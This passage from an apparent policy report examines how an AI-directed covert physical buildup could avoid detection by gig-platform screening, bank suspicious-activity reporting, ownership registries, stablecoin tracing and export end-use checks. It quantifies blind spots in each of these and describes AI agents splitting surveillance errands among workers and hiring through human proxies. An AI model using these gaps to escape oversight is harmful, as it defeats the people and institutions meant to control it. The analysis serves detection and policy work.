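The study also reports 24 disagreements, so the coders agreed on 92% of posts. If each marked about one post in six as relevant, chance alone would give 72% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.72. No division of the labels gives the reported kappa of 0.86 with that many disagreements, so either the kappa or the number of disagreements must be wrong. A kappa of 0.72 would still be respectable. Other totals also conflict. The text gives 50,953 applications from workers, but the figures by channel add up to 29,953. The study is good evidence that RentAHuman had blatant abuse and little or no screening in its first weeks, but its exact percentages are less reliable.

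### Why a harmless-looking job passes

One post in the study asked someone to meet a man called David outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Krook quotes it to illustrate that the site is full of experiments and jokes. Mehta and Deshkumar coded it as reconnaissance or delivery, because an agent had sent a person to a set place at a set time. Both readings fit the text. It is unclear which of the seven rules would flag the post, although the paper reports that every relevant post triggered at least one.

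The same problem arises with seven posts from an automated system called GroundAssist, which had workers phone a public library to confirm its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar concede that such a request looks harmless whatever the answer is used for.

Jobs in a covert physical buildup would often look even more ordinary. Someone fitting out a warehouse for a hidden purpose needs an electrician, a carpenter and a driver, and can advertise for them truthfully. Each advert offers one job at normal pay and contains no forbidden wording, so none of the seven rules applies. Better language software would help little, because the adverts contain nothing about what the building is for.

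Arithmetic makes the same point. If a hidden project's posts look just like harmless ones, a rule flags them at the rate at which it flags harmless ones, about 0.4% here. With 50 such posts, and treating each as independent, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − 0.004)^50 ≈ 18%

Even that overstates the chance of discovery. A reviewer who opened the flagged post would see an advert for a carpenter and correctly close the case under the site's rules. If hidden and harmless projects are equally likely to be flagged, the reviewer can't use the flag to tell them apart.

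JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a July 2026 commentary by an Iranian lawyer, gives an example of errands that are clearly harmful when combined. An agent has one worker confirm when a person leaves a building, another photograph a second address, and a third note which car is parked outside another address. No worker is asked to follow anyone, and only the agent and whoever instructed it see that the errands add up to surveillance. The commentary adds that nobody on the platform's side sees enough to recognize this either.

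That last point depends on how the platform organises its reviews. If all three errands come from one account, the platform has a record of all three and could review accounts instead of single posts. Mehta and Deshkumar used only public data to link 20 jobs to one account, despite its three display names. The platform also has the payment details and private messages. A reviewer who saw an electrician, a carpenter and a driver hired for the same address over four months would know that someone was fitting out a building. An honest builder's account would show the same pattern, so the platform would still have to ask what the building was for and check the answer.

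Account review also works only if the platform's records are complete. One researcher applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did the task and sent a screenshot, but was never accepted or paid. Of 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no worker formally assigned. When people do the work while still applicants, the list of hired workers doesn't reliably show who took part.

The study provides little evidence about physical work, since it counts only 14 posts that required someone to be at a particular place. The job closest to a physical buildup was a $90 commission from an agent with the display name "Bubo Dangerson" for a 3D modeller to design a shell for a robot companion. The post included the line "I need a body" and gave dimensions and the positions of camera holes, and 31 people applied. None of the study's six classes of abuse covers a commission like this, and there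 may have been nothing wrong with it.

### RentAHuman since February

The site's checks that have become visible since its launch mostly concern workers. The JURIST commentary reports that its author registered from Iran and was told that bounties were not available there, which is a check on where a worker lives. RentAHuman's current home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advises hirers to check a worker's "profile verification" or to let an AI agent choose the worker. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles and invites visitors to post any task, but does not mention checks on the people or agents who post.

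Becher reported in March that workers could list their services on the site for free and that a verified account cost $9.99 a month. At the time, the founders were still fixing bugs and payment errors by hand. Techlusive's *AI can now hire humans?* (2026) relays reports of an early flaw that let people impersonate others, which the site apparently fixed within days.

RentAHuman may have added screening of posts without announcing it. In *The Rise of Criminal Bounties on Emerging Hiring Platforms*, Steiner, a developer, describes an approach through the site about an engineering job that turned out to involve running a stranger's code. The account is undated and unverified, but it suggests that bad posts did get through at some stage. Running the seven rules on a fresh download would show whether the crude posts have gone, and would also be the first real test of the rules.

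### Making AI employers identify themselves

A worker who knew that an agent had posted a job might ask who was behind it. In February, RentAHuman gave workers no reliable way to tell whether an agent had posted a job. The field for the type of poster read "human" in 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 from programmatic channels. Two of the others read "other" and one read "founder".

The site's servers already gave each account an identifier based on how it logged in, and Mehta and Deshkumar used that identifier to count programmatic posts. They want the site to show workers how each account logged in and to require accurate labels. Showing the login method would be cheap and more reliable than asking posters to describe themselves, but it would miss agents that use a browser.

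An agent identifier is a lasting label attached to everything an agent does, which a platform can use to look up the system and the person or company responsible for it. If several hiring sites recorded the same identifier, they could connect jobs that each of them sees only in part. The identifier would also help answer a question that JURIST raises about every such job, which is whether the worker's contract is with the agent's developer, the account holder or the platform. But someone has to issue the identifiers and check who is behind them, and sites have to refuse agents that have none. Otherwise, a principal running a model on private hardware could leave the label off.

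Mehta and Deshkumar also propose limits on how fast an account can post, and human approval for jobs above a set risk, based on factors such as price and number of places. Both would restrain mass account fraud, but a slow buildup that hires one tradesman a month would stay below any practical limit. They also want agent software to require human approval before it hires anyone for high-risk work. This would help when an agent goes beyond its user's wishes, but not when the user is the hidden principal. Developers can set conditions too. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) has guidelines for consumer-facing agents, and the company can limit or close accounts it suspects of breaking the policy.

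In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the separate duties for high-risk systems, which include systems for recruiting and managing workers. An employer's duty to tell staff that such a system will be used on them therefore starts only in December 2027. The postponement does not itself change the date for Article 50, so the duty to disclose should already apply to an agent that interviews a barista in Stockholm.

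The exception could matter on a site like RentAHuman, where a provider might argue that every worker expects an AI employer. That argument is weak because most posts in the study came through the web page, and people wrote at least some of those. The article's other duties, on marking generated content and labelling deepfakes, are less relevant to hiring.

Honest agents also have a reason to avoid disclosure, since it may put off applicants, as Luna judged that its own did. A rule that requires every agent to disclose reduces that temptation, and it lets a worker or regulator cite a failure to disclose as a violation. But it does little to deter someone running a covert project, who is already breaking other rules.

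Even full compliance with Article 50 would leave out important information, because the agent does not have to name its principal or explain the work. Learning that a job came from an AI would hardly alarm the hundreds of thousands of people who signed up to RentAHuman knowing that it was meant for AI employers. Toloka's rule for data collection requires both the client's identity and the purpose of the work, and a marketplace could extend it to jobs that involve premises, equipment or repeated deliveries. A dishonest client would invent a company and a purpose, but the platform would then have a specific claim to check, and an electrician sent to do the work could compare that claim with what was in the room.

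## Suspicious-activity reports from banks and payment firms

Someone has to pay the electricians and other workers who do the physical work. Unless the payment is in cash, a bank or payment firm has a record of it, even if the job never went through a hiring site and the AI model runs on private hardware. The law also requires these firms to watch for certain suspicious transactions and report them to the authorities in confidential suspicious-activity reports (SARs).

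US institutions file suspicious-activity reports (SARs) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* counts 4.8 million SARs in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, or about 13,150 a day. Banks and other deposit-takers filed 2.8 million of them, and money services businesses, such as money-transfer firms, filed 1.26 million. About 335,000 registered institutions and other filers send FinCEN at least one type of report.

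### From a new account to a filed report

The process starts with a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a firm verifies who its customer is and whether the stated business is plausible. A person opening an account gives a name, address, date of birth and identification number. A company must also name its beneficial owners, the people who own a large share of it or control it.

Until February 2026, a bank had to repeat the ownership check whenever a company opened another account. FinCEN then dropped that requirement, calling it duplicative. According to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026), a bank must still check ownership when a company opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. If a company changes hands quietly, its bank may therefore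 keep the old owners' names on file for some time.

Once the account is open, software generates alerts by checking its transactions against set rules and the activity the bank expects from that customer. Alerts can also come from a cashier or a police inquiry. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual that US bank examiners use, divides the work after an alert into managing the alert, deciding whether to file a report, writing the report, and monitoring the account for further suspicious activity. The manual warns against setting the number of alerts just to match the number of staff. Otherwise, a bank with too few analysts could reduce its backlog by making the software less sensitive.

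An analyst then has to apply a legal test. A bank must file if transactions add up to $5,000 or more and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that:

- they involve money laundering or other illegal activity;
- the customer arranged them to get around the Bank Secrecy Act; or
- they have no apparent lawful purpose, or are unusual for that customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

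A covert physical buildup would most plausibly meet the third condition. But a reasonable explanation ends the inquiry, and most building work has one.

A bank must file a suspicious-activity report within 30 days of first detecting facts that may justify one. It has another 30 days if it has not identified a suspect, according to *Suspicious Activity Reports (SAR)*, guidance from the OCC, which regulates national banks. For violations that need immediate attention, the rules of the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, also require the bank to telephone the police.

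The filing deadline is counted from detection, so it doesn't limit the time between the payment and the report. Suppose a company makes an odd payment on 1 March. The bank's software raises an alert at the end of the month, and on 21 April an analyst concludes that the facts may justify a report. The bank then has until 21 May to file, or until 20 June if it has no suspect. Even if the bank meets every deadline, 81 days can pass after the payment before any investigator can read the report, or 111 days if there is no suspect.

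Filing a SAR does not freeze an account, so payments may continue. If the activity goes on, the bank can report again. FinCEN used to suggest that each follow-up report cover 90 days and be filed within 120 days of the previous one. Institutions may now use their own risk-based procedures instead, according to guidance from the credit union regulator (NCUA, 2025).

In the United Kingdom, a suspicious-activity report can delay a payment as well as alert the authorities. A bank that suspects it is about to handle the proceeds of crime can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before it makes the payment. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal gives it at least another 31 days to act. This procedure would help against a project funded with stolen money, but a bank has no reason to ask for consent when a company pays a carpenter with legally obtained money.

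### How investigators use the database

Staff at 464 US agencies can search the reports through FinCEN's tool, and they ran 2.52 million searches there in fiscal 2025. Some federal agencies also hold the data in their own systems, where they ran another 61.38 million searches, for a total of more than 63.9 million. A total that large probably includes many automated searches, so it is a poor measure of how many reports people read.

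The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, publish more useful figures. Of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025, 88.6% had at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing about the main subject, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with such a filing. SARs made up 89.3% of the filings that started investigations, so about one investigation in ten began with a SAR.

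Suspicious-activity reports support known cases much more often than they reveal unknown ones. An investigator usually already has a name to search for. For example, a former partner might inform on a contractor, and a search of the database might then find three reports that nobody had acted on.

The 88.6% also includes filings that involve no suspicion. A bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) whenever a customer handles more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and two-thirds of the IRS cases had a CTR on the main subject. A restaurant owner under investigation for tax fraud would probably have a few whether or not the fraud involved cash. The 11.7%, on the other hand, may miss some cases in which a report alerted another agency, which then called in the IRS. Both percentages are shares of the cases investigators opened. Nobody knows how many cases they should have opened, so neither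 percentage is a detection rate.

FBI figures from the same review suggest that the reports are less useful in cases where money isn't the motive.

| FBI programme | Active investigations linked to SARs or CTRs |
|---|---|
| Organised drug crime | 47.6% |
| Complex financial crime | 38.8% |
| Transnational organised crime (foreign terrorist organisations) | 32.8% |
| Public corruption | 27.4% |
| International terrorism | 15.1% |

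International terrorism is probably the closest of these to a covert buildup, because a terrorist cell also spends modest sums on ordinary things for a hidden purpose. It has the lowest share by a wide margin.

Some officials do look for new cases in the reports. The IRS leads or joins review teams in 94 federal court districts, which meet regularly, pick out reports worth pursuing and assign them to an agency (IRS, 2026). If the country's SARs were spread evenly, each district would receive about 140 a day. A team can give most of them a glance at best, and a report about a workshop with unexplained income would compete for attention with reports about drug money and defrauded pensioners.

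The database becomes much more useful once investigators have a suspect. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, they can have FinCEN ask thousands of institutions at once whether they hold accounts for a named person. In fiscal 2025, investigators submitted 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine per subject. If a worker or supplier reported a hidden project and could name the company behind it, investigators could probably find many of the company's accounts quickly.

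### How many reports lead to follow-up

Nineteen large US banks supplied 2017 figures for the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious-activity reports (SARs), or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank among those that tracked follow-up, law enforcement followed up on 4% of SARs. Together, these figures suggest that roughly one alert in 625 led to an inquiry from law enforcement.

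That estimate is rough because several alerts can go into one SAR and a median can differ from an average. The Bank Policy Institute also represents banks, which would like rules that cost them less. Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it, so 4% probably understates how many reports are used. But even if the true share were 20%, four in five reports would lead to no identifiable result.

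The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has better data on cash reports (CTRs). GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the CTRs filed from 2014 to 2023. Investigators presumably read a larger share of SARs, which at least contain a reason for suspicion. An earlier survey, GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), found that more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies used Bank Secrecy Act reports in their investigations. The two findings are compatible, since many investigators may use the database while most of the reports in it stay unread.

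FinCEN's own evidence is more favorable. Of about 1,400 users of its search tool who answered a survey, 86% said the data had been used to open a new investigation. This is compatible with the 11.7% at the IRS, because an investigator who has used the data this way only once can answer yes. FinCEN cautions that the response rate was low. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that objects to warrantless searches of financial records, adds that police will always prefer more information to less.

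Better numbers would require agencies to record which reports helped, but GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that they usually don't. The American Bankers Association complains that a bank typically "hears nothing more" after filing. A bank that correctly reported a strange workshop would have no way of learning that it had been right, and no reason to look for others like it. Reports also take a long time to write. Consumer Finance Monitor cites a Bank Policy Institute survey that put the average at 21.41 hours of work, ten times FinCEN's estimate.

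### Six years of unmonitored payments at TD Bank

All these figures hold only if a bank monitors its payments. On 10 October 2024, TD Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and FinCEN penalised it for violating the Bank Secrecy Act. That penalty made up nearly all of the $1.3 billion in fines FinCEN imposed in fiscal 2025.

According to the US Department of Justice, the bank's software did not monitor domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (ACH), most cheques and several other kinds of transaction. From January 2018 to April 2024, it missed 92% of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. The bank did not substantially update the system between 2014 and 2022, although its regulators and its own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns.

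US employers pay most wages through the ACH network, and many companies use it to pay suppliers. A builder would therefore have relied on the kinds of payment that TD Bank left out of its monitoring. The bank monitored at most 8% of its transaction volume, so even perfect software could have flagged no more than that, and it would have caught almost no ACH payments.

Conspicuous crime also went on there for years. The department said three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. One made large cash deposits and gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000. Employees had seen the cash, so inadequate software was only part of the problem.

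TD Bank is an extreme case, but other institutions have also fallen short. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its second action against the firm, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Outsiders usually learn of such failures only when the penalty is announced. Estimates of bank monitoring should therefore allow for a few large banks that monitor far less than they claim.

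### Why wages and purchases seldom look suspicious

In the small warehouse example, the tenant could be a new company that told its bank it would make furniture. Each month it pays $6,000 in rent and $18,000 in wages to four people. In its second month it buys woodworking machines for $25,000. The rent, the total wages and the machines each come to more than $5,000, but the bank doesn't have to report them because of the amount alone. The payments have an apparent lawful purpose and are what the bank would expect of a furniture maker.

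Banks see little of what the money buys. A card payment shows the merchant, the amount and perhaps a code for the type of shop, but normally not the items bought. A bank can't tell a lathe for table legs from a lathe for something else. The supplier can, but most suppliers have no duty to file SARs. A shop or wholesaler must report a customer who pays more than $10,000 in cash, and FinCEN received 420,400 such reports in fiscal 2025. The supplier has no such duty when a company pays by bank transfer.

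Payroll offences seem harder to find in bank data. From fiscal 2023 to 2025, IRS investigators found a filing on the main subject in 99% of their refund-fraud cases but in only 63% of their employment-tax cases. A bank can see wages leaving an account, but it can't easily see that the employer has kept the tax. A hidden purpose is even harder for the bank to detect, because the wages may be lawful and the employer may pay all the tax on them.

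Incoming money is a better place to look. The furniture maker has no customers, so its account shows spending month after month and no sales. If its funds arrive in a few large transfers from an unrelated company abroad, an analyst could reasonably ask why. But genuine young businesses often lose money too, as Luna's shop did. If the money was stolen, as the Existential Risk Observatory suggested it might be, the victim would also have good reason to report the theft.

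Banks also look for activity that authorities such as FinCEN warn them about. FinCEN lists 12 advisories, alerts, notices and analyses for fiscal 2025, mostly on cartels, terrorism and fraud. A June 2025 advisory on Iran is the only one whose title mentions buying weapons or weapon parts. None concerns purchases or hiring directed by an AI. Such guidance would be hard to write because nobody has a confirmed case to describe.

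Regulators are now encouraging banks to give ordinary customers even less attention. In October 2025, FinCEN published a Treasury official's promise to "de-prioritize low-value activity". A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would have banks direct more attention to higher-risk customers and less to lower-risk ones. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction. The change makes sense for money laundering, where much of the current effort produces reports that nobody uses. But a small domestic company with a payroll and a lease looks much like a typical low-risk customer, so a covert buildup would probably get even less attention than it would now.

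Certain investment advisers will not have to file SARs until January 2028, according to Katten's *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs* (2026). The requirement was originally due to start in January 2026. The delay matters more for tracing where a project's money comes from than for spotting its payments to workers such as electricians.

### Sharing between banks under section 314(b)

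A company might pay wages from one bank, rent from another and suppliers through a payment firm, so none of the three would see the whole pattern. Under Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, institutions that choose to register can compare what they know about a customer when they are trying to uncover money laundering or terrorism.

More than 7,200 institutions, about 4,500 of them banks and other deposit-takers, were registered to share information with one another in fiscal 2025. Roughly 1,690 institutions mentioned such sharing in about 65,480 SARs, or 1.4% of the total, and a little over 80 of those SARs concerned terrorism. The true amount of sharing must be higher, since two banks may share information and decide there is nothing to report. Still, most institutions seem to write most of their reports from their own records.

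Money services businesses, which include many payment firms, filed about a quarter of all SARs but made up only about 5% of the registered institutions. A project that paid its workers through such firms would therefore be harder to piece together.

The law's stated purpose is also narrower than the problem. An analyst who suspects laundering can contact the other bank, but one who only wonders why a furniture maker sells no furniture may not think the section applies. Banks also don't pool all their customers' payments under this section and search them for patterns, so someone has to notice something odd before any sharing starts. Sharing can strengthen one bank's weak suspicion, but it does little when every bank sees an unremarkable customer.

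### The retreat from ownership reporting

If a bank or the police wanted to know who was behind the furniture maker, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was supposed to make that easy to find out. It required most companies to tell FinCEN who their beneficial owners were, meaning anyone who held at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. Law enforcement could search the resulting database, and banks could consult it with the company's consent.

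FinCEN opened the database in January 2024, but an interim rule of March 2025 exempted all US companies and US persons from reporting. According to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), this cut the number of entities that had to report from about 32.5 million to about 124,000. Three of the six agencies in the pilot programme, including the FBI and the IRS investigators, have since lost access or given it up.

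Agencies had not used the database much even before that. Searches rose until September 2024 and then dropped sharply in October. FinCEN officials blame lawsuits and changes to the programme, but the court rulings they cite came in December and January, so the rulings can't explain the initial fall. It is therefore uncertain whether the database would have become an important tool.

On 11 August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* calls the old requirement a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners and says FinCEN will delete what US persons had already reported. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* gives February 2027 as the deadline for the deletion. In March 2026 the database held about 16.4 million reports, about 15,000 of them filed by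 foreign companies.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn the exemption for US companies and stop FinCEN from deleting records. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the suit does not change anyone's current duties and that FinCEN may already have begun the deletion. Three weeks before the suit, the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the Corporate Transparency Act, leaving in place an appeals court's ruling that Congress had the power to pass it. Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026) concludes that the reporting requirement may return. As of late November 2026, US companies remained exempt.

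Banks still have to ask a new corporate customer who owns it, so some of this information is available. But an investigator now has to find the right bank first, and the bank has no government record to check the company's answer against.

The loss of beneficial-ownership information may hinder detection of an AI-directed buildup less than it seems, because beneficial owners are by definition individuals and an AI system is not. If an AI persuaded someone to form a company and sign its papers, that person could truthfully be listed as the sole owner. The record would not reveal the AI's role, but it would give investigators the name and address of a human proxy, who might be willing to talk.

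### Stablecoins and accounts operated by AI agents

A principal could also pay people without a bank by using stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep their value equal to that of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Anyone with the right software can hold stablecoins in a private wallet and send them to another wallet without approval from a bank or payment firm. Most stablecoins move on public ledgers, so anyone can see the amount, the time and the two wallet addresses, but not who controls the wallets.

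People's names are recorded when they exchange the tokens for ordinary money. A carpenter can't usually pay rent in stablecoins, so he sells them through an exchange. US exchanges have to verify their customers' identities and file SARs. The exchange can see that he regularly receives money from a wallet whose owner it can't identify. But he may be one of many freelancers whose clients pay this way, and he can truthfully say that the money is for carpentry.

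The US GENIUS Act of July 2025 will treat issuers of payment stablecoins as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act. But Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN has withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border transfers and to extend the requirement to cryptocurrency.

Authorities can use suspicious-activity reports to find large schemes once they know the pattern. In September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN published an analysis that traced investment scams run from overseas through 33,904 reports of about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity. Those reports covered more than two years, and the scams had victims who lost their savings, which a project that pays its workers on time would not have.

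An AI agent can also use an ordinary bank account. It is not a legal person and can't open one in its own name, so it needs a company, a willing account holder or a false identity. Luna's corporate card came from Andon Labs, a genuine company that would pass a KYC check. Money mules, people who lend or sell the use of their accounts, are an old problem for banks. False identities are getting easier to make. In November 2024 FinCEN warned financial institutions about fraud schemes that use deepfakes (realistic but fake images, audio or video).

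Monitoring software could detect that an agent was operating an account from signs such as payments at all hours, or 30 payments within a minute. But software already pays many companies' bills, and as more customers hand their shopping to agents, these signs will become weaker evidence of anything suspicious. Visa and Mastercard both launched programmes in 2025 that let approved agents pay with special card credentials, which should help banks recognise these payments. As with a label on a job advert, the bank would learn that software had started the payment, but not what the purchase was for.

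US regulators stated jointly in September 2026 that the secrecy of SARs does not prevent a bank from asking a customer about the purpose of a payment or the source of funds. An AI agent could answer such questions by email within seconds, with invoices attached, so a telephone call to the registered owner would be a better test. An owner who had signed the papers for a fee might not know where the money came from or what the machines were for, and learning this would give the bank good grounds to file a report.

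## Export-control checks on buyers

Sellers need a licence to send certain goods abroad. For these goods, export officials ask what a machine can do and where it will be located, which a bank can't see from a payment. An official may later visit the buyer in person, which happens at few other detection points. This visit, called an end-use check, examines whether the foreign buyer is genuine and uses the controlled item as declared.

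### Which exports need a licence

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) gives advanced semiconductors and radars as examples. The State Department licenses exports of most weapons and other defence articles.

Whether a dual-use item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced computing items to companies headquartered in countries such as China. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and people it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and restricts what exporters may send them. Even an item on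 no control list can require a licence if it is meant for a prohibited use, such as making weapons of mass destruction. In principle, that rule could cover almost anything a hidden weapons project bought from abroad, but the exporter would have to know or suspect what the goods were for.

Before shipping, an exporter has to classify the item, find out who will use it, where and for what, and check the names against the government's lists. BIS publishes red flags that should prompt further questions and sometimes writes to companies about particular customers, but it leaves much of the rest to the exporter. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' staff report *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) found that BIS did not require chipmakers' compliance programmes to contain any specific component or undergo outside review. BIS depends heavily on these programmes.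 Its former enforcement chief, Matthew Axelrod, said the bureau "can't succeed by end-use checks and investigations alone", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*.

For six weeks in 2025, exporters also had to trace who owned their customers. A rule issued in September extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. In November, after industry objected, BIS suspended the rule for a year, according to JD Supra's *Export Controls & Sanctions*. During the suspension, a listed company's new subsidiaries were not automatically covered.

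If the exporter applies for a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application, usually with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average. *Export Enforcement*, the bureau's review of 2024, describes a new system that automatically compares the foreign parties on every application with intelligence records. However, a company newly formed for a covert physical buildup would probably not appear in those records.

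The people reviewing a licence application may not see what the government knows about the buyer. BIS writes reports on how trustworthy particular foreign parties are, but GAO found that few staff at the Defense and Energy Departments could open the classified site where it keeps them. Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to start a formal dispute, which would give them access to more information.

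### One check from selection to enforcement

In a pre-licence check, an officer visits the prospective buyer while the application is pending to see whether the buyer is genuine, and BIS can still refuse the licence. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits after delivery and looks for the item. This gives better evidence about how the buyer uses the item, but by then the buyer already has it.

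The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does almost all of its end-use checks after goods have shipped. Its *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, of which 54 were pre-licence checks and 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. If a buildup depended on a single controlled machine, BIS would most likely discover a false buyer only after the machine had arrived.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026) describes how a check proceeds and includes a case in which the process failed near the end. A specialist starts by choosing a shipment from shipping, licensing and intelligence records. The eight specialists the auditors interviewed relied on manual searches and spreadsheets to sort through millions of records. One looked for shipments that were 12 months old, while another went back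 as far as five years. A check can therefore detect a problem long after the shipment, even if the visit itself goes well.

The specialist next notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit with the local US embassy. The buyer often has some warning as a result. On site, the officer looks for the item, collects evidence such as photographs and invoices, and recommends one of three ratings:

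- A favourable rating means that the buyer is using the item in line with the licence and the regulations.
- An unfavourable rating means that there are signs of a violation, for instance that the item has gone to someone else.
- An unverified rating means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or could not be found.

In the case where the process failed, the buyer was supposedly in Hong Kong, but it had no premises there and did not answer the request for a check. The officer recommended putting it on the Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. The specialist never nominated it, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover, so other exporters got no warning about the buyer from the list.

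After an unfavourable check, the specialist is supposed to open an investigative lead and put the buyer on an internal watch list, which brings extra scrutiny to future licence applications. Special agents may then build a case that ends in a warning letter, a fine, a ban on receiving US exports or a prosecution. A case usually takes four to five years. BIS opened 290 cases on exports to Russia and Belarus during the period the auditors studied and had closed only seven of them.

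A site visit would be a stronger test of an AI-directed company than a request for documents, because a person has to let the officer in and show them the machine. But that person could be an unwitting proxy who answers every question honestly. The officer is also there to check only one item, so if the machine is where the licence says it should be and is doing the declared work, the rating will be favourable regardless of what else happens at the site.

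### How few shipments officers visit

The House of Representatives' *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), a bill introduced in July 2025, reports over 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024 and only 11 US export control officers abroad in 2025. Official documents support both figures, with small differences. BIS's review counts over 1,440 checks in 60 countries, but for the calendar year. BIS told the Inspector General that it had 11 officers in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported the same number, in nine countries, in December 2024.

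The number of checks rose from 1,033 in 2013 to 1,840 in fiscal 2025. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of the 2025 checks, or roughly 1,620. If there were still 11 officers, each did about 147 that year, or three a week, often while responsible for several countries. The bill would require at least 20 officers, who could make about 2,900 checks a year at the same pace. Congress has since provided money for more officers, and BIS says it is hiring many more enforcement staff in 2026.

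Senate staff blame the shortage on a lack of money. They report that BIS's core budget for export controls has barely grown since 2010 after inflation, while its licensing workload doubled between 2012 and 2023. GAO, however, calculates that BIS's total funding rose by 52% after inflation between fiscal 2013 and 2024. Part of the difference comes from a new office that protects American communications technology from foreign threats. That office received more than half of the added positions, and its staff do not inspect foreign buyers.

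The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) provides the figures needed to calculate how rarely officers verify exports to China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 1 in 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 1 in 24,600 |
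| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 1 in 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 1 in 10,300 |
| All five years | 9,349,553 | 642 | 1 in 14,600 |

The auditors describe this coverage as less than 1% of exports, which is true but suggests far more coverage than the five-year share of about 0.007%.

BIS objects to such comparisons. In its reply to the May audit, which also used the 1% figure, it pointed out that most US exports fall outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, pose no security risk. The objection is fair, but the share selected for checks would be small even with a better denominator. If only one in a hundred exports to China and Hong Kong had been worth checking, and BIS had chosen all its verifications from among those, it would still have selected only about 0.7% of them.

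Of the 642 verifications, the auditors found 99 that had stayed open in BIS's case system for months or years. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, and the other 76 were overdue for closure, half by more than a year. Among those 76, specialists had failed to open investigative leads for five checks and to add Chinese parties to the watch list after 13 checks. BIS managers did not know about the backlog until the auditors told them, because the system cannot send reminders and supervisors have to open each record by hand.

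The May audit found similar gaps in checks related to Russia and Belarus. Officers made 676 such checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023.

| Rating | Checks | Share | What the auditors found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 544 | 80.5% | Reviewed 25 of them |
| Unfavourable | 38 | 5.6% | 7 had no investigative lead |
| Unverified | 94 | 13.9% | 15 never led to a watch-list entry |

The auditors reviewed all 132 checks rated poor and 25 of those rated favourable. The case system lacked supporting records, such as shipping papers or photographs, for 111 of these 157 checks (71%). That percentage may not apply to all 676 checks, because the auditors deliberately focused on those rated poor. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of the 111, but for seven checks they could not find even the officer's trip report.

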